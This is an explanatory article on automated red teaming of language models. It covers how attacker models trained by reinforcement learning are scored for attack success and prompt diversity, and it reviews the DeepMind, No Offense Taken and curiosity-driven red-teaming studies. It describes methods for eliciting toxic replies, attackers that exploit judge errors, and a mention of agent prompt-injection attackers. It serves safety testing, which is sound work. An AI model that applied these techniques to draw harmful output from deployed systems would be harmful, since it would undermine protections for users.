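# Trading attack success against prompt diversity in automated red teaming

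## What automated red teaming optimises, and how success and diversity are measured

Red teaming a language model means looking for prompts that draw out harmful, private or otherwise unwanted replies, so that testers find them before users do. Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers use a second language model to write many of the prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, set out an arrangement that later work has largely kept. One model, the attacker, writes test prompts, the model under test, called the target, replies to them, and a judge scores each reply for harm. The judge is usually a classifier, but it can also be another language model or a few lines of code that look for a social security number.

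Testers want the attacker's prompts to succeed, but also to differ from one another, since a thousand rewordings of one question expose only one fault. Developers also train the target to refuse successful prompts, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiveR-CT* that a broad collection of prompts better prepares the target for requests not covered in training. However, the usual way of making an attacker more successful also makes it more repetitive.

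### The training loop

An untrained attacker finds some failures if it writes enough prompts. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes these failures more frequent. The attacker receives a short instruction and writes a prompt, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker to make high-scoring prompts more likely, and the cycle repeats. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker wrote 512,000 prompts per run.

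Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard aim as maximising the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R(y) is the judge's score for the target's reply y, π is the attacker, and π₀ is the model from which its training started. The second term, weighted by β, keeps π close to π₀. Without it, the attacker is rewarded only for success.

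An attacker trained on success alone repeats itself because training strengthens a prompt in proportion to how often the attacker already writes it. Suppose two prompts always succeed and everything else fails, and the attacker writes the first prompt 20% of the time and the second 10%. The average reward is 0.3, so both prompts beat the average by 0.7. But training strengthens the first by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the second by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The first prompt's lead grows, so the next update favours it even more. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this feedback loop for an idealised learner that picks directly among outcomes, and concludes that better exploration only delays the collapse. A real attacker builds its prompts word by word, so the proof does not carry over exactly, but Hong and colleagues describe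 the same pattern in practice, where training finds a few prompts that work and keeps reinforcing them.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's prompts whose replies the judge scores at or above a threshold τ:

success rate = (number of prompts with R(y) ≥ τ) / (number of prompts)

Zhao and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reply that scores 0.51 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. Raising τ lowers the success rate even when the attacker and target stay the same. Hong and colleagues therefore report results across a range of thresholds.

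A measured success rate is only as reliable as the judge that classifies the replies. Hong and colleagues print examples of "toxic" replies from a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model. In one, the model politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, yet the classifier gave the reply a 94% probability of being toxic. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Testers care whether a reply breaks the rules they have in mind, and the judge only approximates this. They also point out that studies use "success rate" for different quantities. Some send each prompt once, while others sample many replies and keep the best. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 10% success rate when sent once, but an 88% chance of working at least once in twenty tries. Two published success rates are comparable only if the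 judge, the threshold and the number of tries match.

### Three measures of diversity

The oldest of the common measures counts shared wording. It uses BLEU, a machine translation score based on how many short runs of words a text shares with a group of reference texts. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) applied BLEU to a model's own output by scoring each text in a set V against all the others and averaging the scores.

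self-BLEU(V) = average over x in V of BLEU(x, all of V except x)

Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means less diversity. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both report one minus self-BLEU, so higher values in their tables mean more diversity. Because self-BLEU compares only words, it treats two prompts that ask for the same thing in different vocabulary as unrelated.

Embedding distance tries to capture meaning instead. An embedding model turns each prompt x into a vector φ(x), and prompts with similar meanings should receive vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

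d(x, x′) = 1 − φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

Averaging d over every pair of different prompts gives the mean pairwise distance of the set.

The third measure is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from the way ecologists count species. Put the similarity of every pair of n prompts into an n × n table K, with 1 for identical prompts and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which add up to 1. Then

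Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

When the prompts fall into groups of exact copies, with nothing in common between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. The score is then the effective number of kinds of prompt, which ranges from 1 when all n prompts are identical to n when they are all completely different.

Two sets of four prompts show how the measures differ. The first set has two copies each of two prompts, and the second has three copies of one prompt and one copy of the other. The two prompts share no words and have similarity 0.

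| Measure | Two identical pairs | Three identical, one different |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 4 of 6 pairs differ: 0.67 | 3 of 6 pairs differ: 0.50 |
| Vendi score | shares ½ and ½: 2.0 | shares ¾ and ¼: about 1.75 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The measures record different things, so they can rank the two sets differently without any figure being wrong. Mean distance and the Vendi score rate the two pairs, where the attacker divides its effort evenly, as more diverse. Self-BLEU rates the other set as more diverse because every prompt in the two pairs has an exact copy and scores 1, while the odd prompt out in the second set scores 0 and lowers the average.

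Friedman and Dieng point out another weakness of mean distance, which is that it rises more slowly as variety grows. For a large set of prompts divided evenly among two, four and eight unrelated kinds, the mean distance is roughly 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of texts in which they controlled the number of categories (variety), how evenly the texts filled them (balance), and how far apart the categories lay (disparity). The four-prompt example above changes only balance. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but on Wikipedia sentences its agreement with the true ordering fell to about half. They advise against it and recommend Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score. Results also depended on the embedding model. Mean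 pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, the small model Zhao and colleagues use to measure diversity, but reasonable on both with another model. Wikipedia sentences are not attack prompts, so the ranking may not transfer, but a small lead in mean pairwise distance is weak evidence that one attacker's prompts are more varied than another's.

### Success belongs to a prompt, diversity to a set

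A judge can score the reply to each prompt separately, but diversity is defined only for a set of prompts, and some measures of it depend on the set's size. Self-BLEU tends to rise as prompts are added, even if the attacker has not changed, because each new prompt gives the others one more text to overlap with. The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of prompts, so a set of 50 can score at most 50. (Some of Zhao and colleagues' Vendi figures are below 0.1, although the raw score is never less than 1, so they appear to have divided by the set size.) Mean pairwise distance does not drift with set size because it is an average over pairs.

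The problem is acute in red teaming because attackers find very different numbers of successful prompts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, deal with it by fixing a size k, drawing subsets of k prompts at random from each attacker's set, and averaging the scores:

self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = average of self-BLEU(W) over subsets W of V with k members

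Earlier work drew a single subset. Lee and colleagues draw 100 subsets, which makes the estimate steadier. Hong and colleagues also draw 100 subsets, each of 100 prompts, to compute both self-BLEU and embedding distance.

Using subsets of equal size makes the comparison fair, but it measures the variety within a small sample rather than across the whole collection. An attacker with 10,000 unrelated kinds of prompt would look almost as diverse as one with 100,000, because a sample of 100 prompts from either would contain hardly any repeats. Researchers must also still choose which prompts to sample from, and counting only the successful ones can change how methods rank.

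### The KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the fluency score

Most attackers train with extra terms besides the judge's score. One is the KL penalty, the second term in Hong and colleagues' formula, which is the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the prompts x that the attacker writes. It is large when the attacker often writes prompts that its starting model would almost never produce. Perez and colleagues added it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto one high-reward prompt, and it also keeps the text close to ordinary language.

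Its effect has an exact form. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the standard result that the best attacker under a KL penalty is the starting model, reweighted by reward:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(R(x) / β)

where R(x) is the average score that prompt x earns. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a β of 0.5 makes a successful prompt about 7 times more likely relative to a failing one than it was at the start. A β of 0.1 makes it about 22,000 times more likely. Two equally successful prompts keep whatever ratio they had in the starting model. The penalty can therefore preserve variety that was already there, but it cannot create any.

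This makes the penalty a crude tool for training an attacker, whose starting model is usually an ordinary language model with no special talent for attack. Hong and colleagues found that raising β gave more diverse prompts but fewer successful ones, and that no value they tried gave both diversity and success. Outside red teaming, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy, provided the starting model is reasonably capable. The size of the reduction varies a great deal between tasks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with the strongest penalty tested solved 83% of problems within eight tries on one task and kept about as much diversity as it had started with. On a mathematical task, it solved 21% with the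 same penalty, compared with 82% when trained with a method that rehearsed earlier solutions.

The entropy bonus rewards the attacker for spreading probability over many prompts. It adds −log π(x), multiplied by a small weight, to the reward for each prompt, so prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write get a larger bonus. The KL penalty is closely related, since it amounts to an entropy bonus plus a reward for text that is likely under the starting model. Neither term takes into account which prompts the attacker has already written, so an attacker can keep choosing randomly from the same set of prompts. Hong and colleagues therefore added a novelty reward for prompts unlike earlier ones.

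Rewards for randomness and novelty can favour strings of random letters, which hardly ever repeat and so would score as highly diverse. Users do not type such strings, and a tester learns little from them. A fluency score, which many papers call a gibberish score, discourages them. Hong and colleagues run each prompt through a public classifier and subtract the estimated probability that it is gibberish from the reward. The classifier sorts text into four levels: noise, word salad, mildly ungrammatical text and clean text. Zhao and colleagues use the probability that the prompt is clean text.

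### Comparing methods on two aims at once

With two numbers per method, "better" needs a definition. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both aims and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates. Suppose a tester runs method P at three settings of its diversity weight and method Q at one, with these invented results:

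| Run | Success rate | Diversity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P, low weight | 90% | 0.20 |
| P, middle weight | 70% | 0.55 |
| P, high weight | 40% | 0.80 |
| Q | 60% | 0.50 |

P at its middle weight dominates Q. The three runs of P form the frontier, and choosing among them depends on how much diversity the tester would give up for more success. The middle weight wins with 1.25 if the tester adds the two columns, but the low weight wins with 2.00 against 1.95 if success counts double. In 2022, Perez and colleagues described several of their test sets as lying on such a frontier.

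Each row is an operating point, the balance of success and diversity at which someone ran a method and reported the result. If the tester had published only P's low-weight run beside Q, readers would have seen that one method had more success and the other more diversity, with no reason to prefer either. They would have needed the middle-weight run to see that P could beat Q on both.

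## The first measured trade-off: DeepMind's 2022 study of a chatbot

DeepMind published the first measurement of this trade-off in February 2022. Perez and colleagues tested several attackers on one chatbot and plotted how often each drew an offensive reply against how varied its questions were.

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which was DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher with a written introduction that cast it as a respectful and polite assistant. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different introduction. The judge was a smaller version, with 1.4 billion parameters, that DeepMind had trained to recognise offensive remarks in conversation. A reply counted as offensive if the judge assigned at least a 50% probability to its being offensive. Every test was a single question of the kind that opens a conversation.

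### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, involves no training. The attacker continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and the researchers kept its text up to the first question mark. They collected half a million different questions, and the chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

The other methods start from this pool. In stochastic few-shot generation, the researchers put five zero-shot questions at the top of the list and let the attacker add a similar one. They draw a new set of five at random for each question the attacker generates, with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the judge's score for the reply and T is a temperature setting. At T = 0.1, the value in the main experiment, a question whose reply scored 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.

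Supervised learning instead changes the attacker itself. The researchers trained Gopher to imitate the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, going through them only once so that it would not memorise them. Reinforcement learning then continued from this supervised attacker, with the loss

α · (KL penalty) + (1 − α) · (reinforcement-learning loss)

The penalty here measures distance from the supervised attacker, which is already more likely to ask successful questions, rather than from the original Gopher. The researchers tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

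For comparison, the researchers also put human-written questions to the chatbot. These came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, for which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots into offensive remarks. The dataset contains 2,598 opening questions, so they evaluated the same number from each attacker. Their version of self-BLEU takes each question's highest overlap with a sample of 1,000 questions from the same set, on a scale from 0 to 100. An appendix adds other measures, including the share of three-word runs that are unique and the entropy of those runs, which is higher when the text uses many different runs about equally often.

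| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Unique three-word runs | Entropy (higher is more diverse) | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot, T = 0.1 | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 9.08 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 | 13.5% |
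| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 | 18.9% |
| Human writers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 | 35.6% |

Among the six automated attackers, each gain in success comes with a loss of diversity on every measure in the table, but the size of the loss varies a great deal. Reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 raises the supervised attacker's success rate from 8.7% to 13.9% and adds only 2 points of self-BLEU. Lowering α to 0.35 doubles the success rate but adds more than 27 points. Lowering it again to 0.3 adds only 5 points but cuts the share of unique three-word runs by almost a third.

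At α = 0.3, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Some of the successful zero-shot questions had already asked this, so training amplified an existing theme. In principle, this attacker would need only about 44,000 questions to collect as many offensive replies as zero-shot generation got from half a million. But needing fewer questions helps a tester little if most of those replies concern invisibility.

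### Why a lower alpha buys success with diversity

Dividing the loss by 1 − α does not change which attacker is best. It gives the formula from the previous section, reward minus β times the KL penalty, with

β = α / (1 − α)

The three settings correspond to β values of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. A lower α therefore weakens the pull towards the supervised attacker and lets the reward change the attacker's questions more.

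*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this to updating a belief. The starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and β determines how much the evidence counts.

DeepMind's choice of reward also pushes the attacker towards repetition. For a reply that the judge considers offensive with probability r, the attacker earns

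R = −log(1 − r)

This reward has no upper limit. A reply with r = 0.90 earns 2.3 and one with r = 0.99 earns 4.6, although each counts as one success in the results. If two questions reliably draw these replies, the best attacker under the penalty multiplies the odds of asking the second rather than the first by 10^(1/β), which is about 32 at α = 0.4, 72 at α = 0.35 and 215 at α = 0.3. The attacker thus abandons many questions that work in favour of a few that the judge scores slightly higher. These multipliers describe an ideal attacker. The actual runs also adjusted for the scale of the rewards and may not have reached the optimum, so the multipliers indicate only the direction of the effect in those runs, not its size.

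In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that when the penalty is weak, a model that repeats itself may be the correct solution to the problem its designers set. They propose raising the reward for good outputs that the starting model seldom writes.

### The claim of a Pareto frontier

Perez and colleagues write that the zero-shot, few-shot, reinforcement-learning and human questions form a Pareto frontier. They leave out supervised learning because the human questions beat it on both aims, succeeding more often (11.7% against 8.7%) and overlapping less (a self-BLEU of 48.5 against 49.8). The difference in self-BLEU is small, but the other diversity measures also favor the human questions. Without the human questions, supervised learning would be on the frontier too, because no other attacker in the table beats it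 on both aims.

The rest of the frontier depends more on the choice of diversity measure. By entropy, the human questions are both more diverse and more successful than the zero-shot and few-shot ones, which leaves only the human and reinforcement-learning questions on the frontier. By unique three-word runs, the human questions are more diverse than the few-shot ones but not the zero-shot ones. The paper describes the results under other measures as similar, and the six automated attackers do keep the same order throughout, but the rank of the human questions changes.

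A larger difficulty comes from the paper's appendix, which repeats the two untrained methods with a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the attacker. With few-shot generation at T = 0.001, this much smaller model drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a self-BLEU of 33.7. It beats the zero-shot, few-shot, supervised and human questions in the table on both attack success and diversity, whichever diversity measure one uses. Only the reinforcement-learning attackers still do better on either aim, and the one at α = 0.4 leads by just half a percentage point of success. With 2,598 questions each, chance could easily produce that gap.

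The small attacker's results also suggest that attacks can succeed more often without becoming less diverse. As the researchers lowered T from 1 to 0.001, its success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, while self-BLEU stayed between 32.8 and 33.7. But the share of its questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. At α = 0.4, the large reinforcement-learning attacker reached about the same success rate with 13.5% offensive questions. A tester who wants to know how the chatbot treats polite users might well prefer that attacker, despite its more repetitive wording. The main plot shows the offensiveness of the questions only as the colour of each point, and the frontier claim doesn't take it into account.

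Perez and colleagues describe the attacker at α = 0.4 as about as successful and diverse as the human adversaries. The numbers support this, but the comparison needs care because the workers had written their questions for other chatbots, while the attacker had learned from Gopher's replies. The attacker had also learned from the judge that later scored it, so it could gain from the judge's mistakes. The judge's verdicts were right 84.5% of the time on the human dataset.

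People and models can get similar scores while finding different faults. The researchers listed the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that most strongly signalled offence, and 37 of them never appear in the human dataset. Self-BLEU cannot detect this difference because it compares questions only with others from the same source. Perez and colleagues recommend automated attackers as a complement to human testers. They also present the different methods as useful in combination, some for coverage and others for imitating determined adversaries.

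The evidence for the shape of the trade-off is thin. The paper reports one result for each of three values of α, and diversity drops most sharply between 0.4 and 0.35. These points do not show whether the decline is steady over that range or happens suddenly at some value within it. The plot also covers only one chatbot and one kind of harm. The paper tests for leaked training data and invented contact details as well, but it does not compare the methods on those. Later work varied the penalty further, and Hong and colleagues found no KL weight that matched their novelty reward on both attack success and diversity.

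### A small replication

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with smaller public models. Their attacker was GPT-2 large, with about 770 million parameters, and their main target was the chatbot BlenderBot. Like DeepMind, they trained a supervised attacker on successful zero-shot questions, but they also trained a second one on successful few-shot questions. They then trained both further with reinforcement learning.

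| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.67% | 37.00 |
| Few-shot | 14.7% | 39.48 |
| Supervised, on zero-shot questions | 3.71% | 45.02 |
| Supervised, on few-shot questions | 42.05% | 50.96 |
| Reinforcement learning, from the zero-shot version | 4.15% | 38.81 |
| Reinforcement learning, from the few-shot version | 68.91% | 59.48 |

Supervised learning on zero-shot questions again falls short of the frontier, this time even without human questions in the comparison. Few-shot generation has four times its success rate and less overlap. The reinforcement-learning attacker that started from the supervised one also beats it on both aims, with a success rate less than half a percentage point higher and a self-BLEU more than six points lower. In DeepMind's study, by contrast, reinforcement learning always made the supervised attacker more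 repetitive. The other five methods form a frontier on which higher success goes with lower diversity.

The choice of training questions mattered more here than the choice of training method. Reinforcement learning reached 68.91% with the few-shot questions but only 4.15% with the zero-shot questions. Few-shot questions also did better when Srivastava and colleagues measured offensive replies from two other chatbots, where the most successful attacker scored 74.49% and 44.90%.

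Like DeepMind's attacker, that one was repetitive, and a single sexual word appeared in 83% of the lines it wrote. The few-shot questions already used the word often, and training on them made it more frequent. Yet the attacker's self-BLEU was only 59.48, compared with 84.4 for the DeepMind attacker whose questions centered on invisibility. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the teams may have computed them differently. But repeating one word in otherwise different sentences raises self-BLEU very little, so an attacker can narrow to a single subject and still have a score that suggests moderate variety.

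## Adding novelty to the reward: curiosity-driven red teaming

DeepMind's researchers controlled how varied their trained attacker stayed mainly through the strength of the penalty that held it near its starting model. Hong and colleagues added a second control with curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT), which keeps every prompt the attacker writes during training and rewards the attacker for writing prompts unlike them. The idea comes from research on exploration in reinforcement learning, where a reward for unfamiliar situations keeps a learner searching after it has found one way to succeed.

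### The reward, term by term

CRT trains the attacker to maximise the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ_E · log π(x) + λ_B · B_BLEU(x) + λ_C · B_cos(x)

The judge's score and the KL penalty are the standard terms, and the third term is the entropy bonus. B_BLEU(x) is minus the self-BLEU score of prompt x against all earlier prompts. B_cos(x) is minus the cosine similarity between x and the earlier prompts. The printed formula sums these similarities, but the appendix treats the term as having the same range as the judge's score, which would be true only of an average. Both "novelty rewards" are penalties for similarity, so a new kind of prompt gets a higher reward only because it is penalized less.

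| Term | What it encourages | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | Toxic replies | 1 |
| KL penalty | Staying near the starting model | 0.001 |
| Entropy bonus | Spreading probability over many prompts | 0.01 |
| Self-BLEU novelty | New wording | 1.0 |
| Cosine novelty | New meaning | 1.0 |

For targets that answer instructions, the researchers also apply their gibberish penalty, with a coefficient of 1.

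As an invented example of how the novelty terms work, suppose the attacker finds a prompt that the judge scores at 0.9, with a self-BLEU of 0.3 and an average cosine similarity of 0.2 to all earlier prompts. Its reward, ignoring the two small terms, is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the attacker writes the same prompt again, self-BLEU rises to 1 because a single earlier copy is a perfect match, while the average cosine similarity barely changes because that copy is one of thousands of earlier prompts. The reward falls to −0.3. A new prompt with the original similarities and a judge score of only 0.5 earns 0, which is more than the repeat earns.

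The entropy bonus has a large effect despite its small coefficient. If the starting model is equally likely to write two prompts with rewards of 0.95 and 0.96, the best possible attacker under a KL penalty of 0.001 alone would write the second about 22,000 times as often as the first. Adding the entropy bonus lowers this ratio to exp(0.01/0.011), or about 2.5, because both terms penalise log π(x) and their coefficients add up to 0.011. These ratios describe the theoretical optimum, and real training runs stop well short of it.

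### Experiments on small targets

The attacker in every experiment was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. The first target was also a GPT-2, fine-tuned on film reviews. The attacker received the first four words of a review and added up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and the target continued the text. Two other targets, GPT2-alpaca and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, respond to instructions. For these, the attacker received three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth. Each method generated 100,000 prompts in the review task and 40,000 in the instruction task, and the researchers ran it with three random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training).

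They compared CRT with ordinary reinforcement learning, with DeepMind's zero-shot and few-shot methods, and with a 2023 method by Casper and colleagues that rewards variety in the target's replies instead of in the prompts. They plotted the results as curves across a range of toxicity thresholds. One curve shows the share of prompts whose replies reach each threshold, and the others show the diversity of only those successful prompts.

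The curves cover every prompt an attacker wrote during training, whereas DeepMind sampled questions from attackers after training. Covering all of training suits a tester who wants the largest useful collection of prompts. However, an attacker can then look diverse by moving from one narrow theme to the next, even if it is repetitive at any given moment.

On the film-review task, CRT drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, and its successful prompts were more diverse by both self-BLEU and embedding distance. Against GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, it also succeeded more often at every threshold. Hong and colleagues suggest that toxic replies are harder to find in these tasks, so an attacker that keeps exploring finds more of them. If so, the ordinary attackers fell short of the frontier because they became repetitive before finding the best prompts, and more exploration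 could improve both success and diversity.

A further test used two stronger targets, Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, with 120,000 prompts per run. CRT found about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9, while the researchers reported about 500 for the other methods. Against Vicuna, the method that rewards varied replies had the highest success rate, but most of its successful prompts were exact copies of one another.

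Averaging the four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning against GPT-3.5 is misleading. Two runs found successful prompts and repeated them, while the other two wrote varied prompts that rarely worked. The runs produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts above 0.9. An average would suggest moderate success and moderate diversity, a combination that none of the runs showed.

CRT also had an advantage in these comparisons because its reward includes the same two kinds of similarity that the researchers used to measure diversity, while the other attackers trained on neither. The number of different prompts is a partial check on this advantage, since it depends only on exact matches. The variety of Dolly's replies is another check. It was higher with CRT than with the method that rewards reply variety directly, perhaps because that method compares replies only within the current batch and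 so can return to old ones.

Neither check shows whether the prompts cover many kinds of fault. Hong and colleagues print nine successful prompts per method from the Dolly experiment. Eight of the nine from ordinary reinforcement learning are versions of one question. CRT's nine all differ, but five concern sex. Several are also unfinished sentences, which exploit Dolly's tendency to continue a text when it should answer an instruction. Nine hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but later work found the same weakness on a larger scale. *PIPETTE* (2026) studies attackers that plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads, and reports that these attackers can satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies. The attackers' estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped rising during training. *PIPETTE* adds a separate reward for strategies the attacker has not yet covered.

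### The 196 prompts against Llama 2

The result that drew the most attention was on Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies. Meta had measured 0% toxic replies on a standard set of prompts. CRT, with an attacker about one-fiftieth the size of its target, produced 196 prompts that drew replies the judge classed as toxic.

For this experiment, the researchers switched the judge to the toxicity classifier from Meta's tests. That makes the comparison with Meta's 0% fair, but the classifier flagged other harmless replies besides the one about becoming a doctor, mentioned earlier. It gave a 99% probability of toxicity to a reply in which Llama 2 denied that cats can be friends with humans, and 91% to one stating that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house.

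The experiment's setup helps explain these replies. The researchers told Llama 2 to explain the problem whenever a question made no sense, and in most of the printed examples it does so, often when the question is sensible. These polite corrections seem to trigger the classifier. Training an attacker on the classifier's scores would reward it for eliciting them, since a false alarm scores as high as a real failure.

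196 is also a small number. If the run was as long as the one against Dolly, as the description implies, it contained about 40,000 prompts, so the success rate was roughly 0.5%. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 would produce about the same count against a target that never produces a toxic reply.

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to attack Llama 2 for five minutes each. None of the 100 prompts they wrote drew a reply that scored above 0.5, which the researchers present as evidence for automated testing. But at a success rate of 0.5%, CRT would also fail on all 100 prompts about 60% of the time, so the human test was too short to show that CRT was better.

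The evidence for the main judge is stronger, though not as strong as the paper suggests. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 3,000 Dolly replies from each method, and its labels matched their classifier's on about 76% of replies. The classifier flagged 94% of the replies that GPT-4 labeled toxic, but GPT-4 labeled only 71% of the flagged replies toxic. The paper's table of agreements implies an even lower share, about 53%. Between a quarter and a half of the "successes" in that sample may therefore be harmless by GPT-4's standard. This affects every method's success rate, so it does not by itself explain CRT's lead. The researchers did not report the same check on the Llama 2 replies, where it was needed most. According to an account from their laboratory, MIT CSAIL, they want to explore using a language model as the judge, which a user could base on a company's own policy document.

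### Which terms produced the variety

The researchers returned to the film-review task to test which parts of the reward mattered. They first tried simpler ways to make ordinary reinforcement learning produce more varied prompts. Changing the KL weight only traded attack success against diversity, as the earlier sections described. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker choose less likely words more often, increased diversity. But even at a temperature of 2.0, the attacker remained far less diverse than CRT at 0.7.

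They then added CRT's terms separately and in combination. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and embedding distance but left self-BLEU unchanged. Both novelty rewards increased diversity, and the self-BLEU reward improved embedding distance as well as diversity of wording. All three terms together gave the most diverse prompts, with a success rate similar to those of the other combinations. This supports the researchers' view that a memory of earlier prompts increases variety more than added randomness does.

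Later attackers have kept the two novelty terms but changed which past prompts they compare new ones with. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares each new prompt only with earlier successful ones, so it doesn't penalize the attacker for writing prompts similar to those that failed. That makes sense when a failed prompt was close to working and a small change might fix it.

Hong and colleagues tested the weights themselves less thoroughly. A weight of 1.0 worked best for each novelty reward. The entropy weight made little difference until it reached 1.0, where success fell considerably. They varied the weights only on this one task, with a weak target that produces toxic text fairly readily.

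### What fixed weights can and cannot select

CRT's reward is a weighted sum, because its designers choose the coefficients before training and add up the results. Such a reward has a limitation that tuning cannot remove. Suppose a tester can choose among three trained attackers, with invented scores:

| Attacker | Success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 |

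None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. A tester who finds A too repetitive and B too weak might reasonably want C. Now give diversity a weight w between 0 and 1 and success the remaining 1 − w. The totals are

A: 0.95 − 0.90w  
C: 0.70 − 0.45w  
B: 0.40 + 0.20w

| Weight on diversity | A | C | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.680 | 0.565 | 0.460 | A |
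| 0.45 | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.490 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.500 | A and B tie |
| 0.55 | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.510 | B |
| 0.70 | 0.320 | 0.385 | 0.540 | B |

C beats A only when w is above 0.56, and it beats B only when w is below 0.46. No weight satisfies both conditions, so C never wins. As w passes 0.50, the choice switches from A to B, and success drops from 0.95 to 0.40. A tester who raised the weight in tiny steps would see no change until that drop, and might conclude that no attacker existed between A and B.

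A plot of success against diversity shows why. Every point on the straight line between A and B has scores that add up to 1.00. C's scores add up to 0.95, so C lies slightly inside the line, where the frontier bends inward. Choosing weights is like setting the slope of a ruler, which then slides in from the corner where both scores are highest until it touches a point. At any slope, the ruler touches A or B before it reaches C.

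De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state that if every weight is positive, the best solution to a weighted sum is always on the frontier. The reverse holds only if the frontier has no inward bends. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls points like C "unsupported", which is the standard term. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, show that when the whole frontier curves inward, weights can select only its two ends. They warn that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions and are risky when nobody knows the frontier's shape in advance.

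The limitation disappears when the frontier bulges outward. If C had a diversity of 0.35 instead of 0.25, its scores would add up to 1.05, and it would win for every w between about 0.45 and 0.55. Finding such points can still take some care. Das and Dennis (1997) observed in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* that evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced points on the frontier, so a tester who tries a few round values of w may get several nearly identical attackers and miss a wide stretch of the frontier.

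Pooling prompts from different attackers can also straighten an inward bend. Suppose the tester takes 55% of the prompts from A and 45% from B. The pool's success rate is the weighted average of theirs, about 0.70. If diversity means average cosine distance, a large pool's diversity is at least the weighted average too, because the average distance between A's prompts and B's is at least the mean of the average distances within each set. The pool therefore scores at least 0.30 on diversity and beats C. This diversity guarantee does not hold for self-BLEU, and the tester has to train both attackers. Still, the missing middle results from picking a single attacker by its total score, and a tester can sometimes reach it by pooling.

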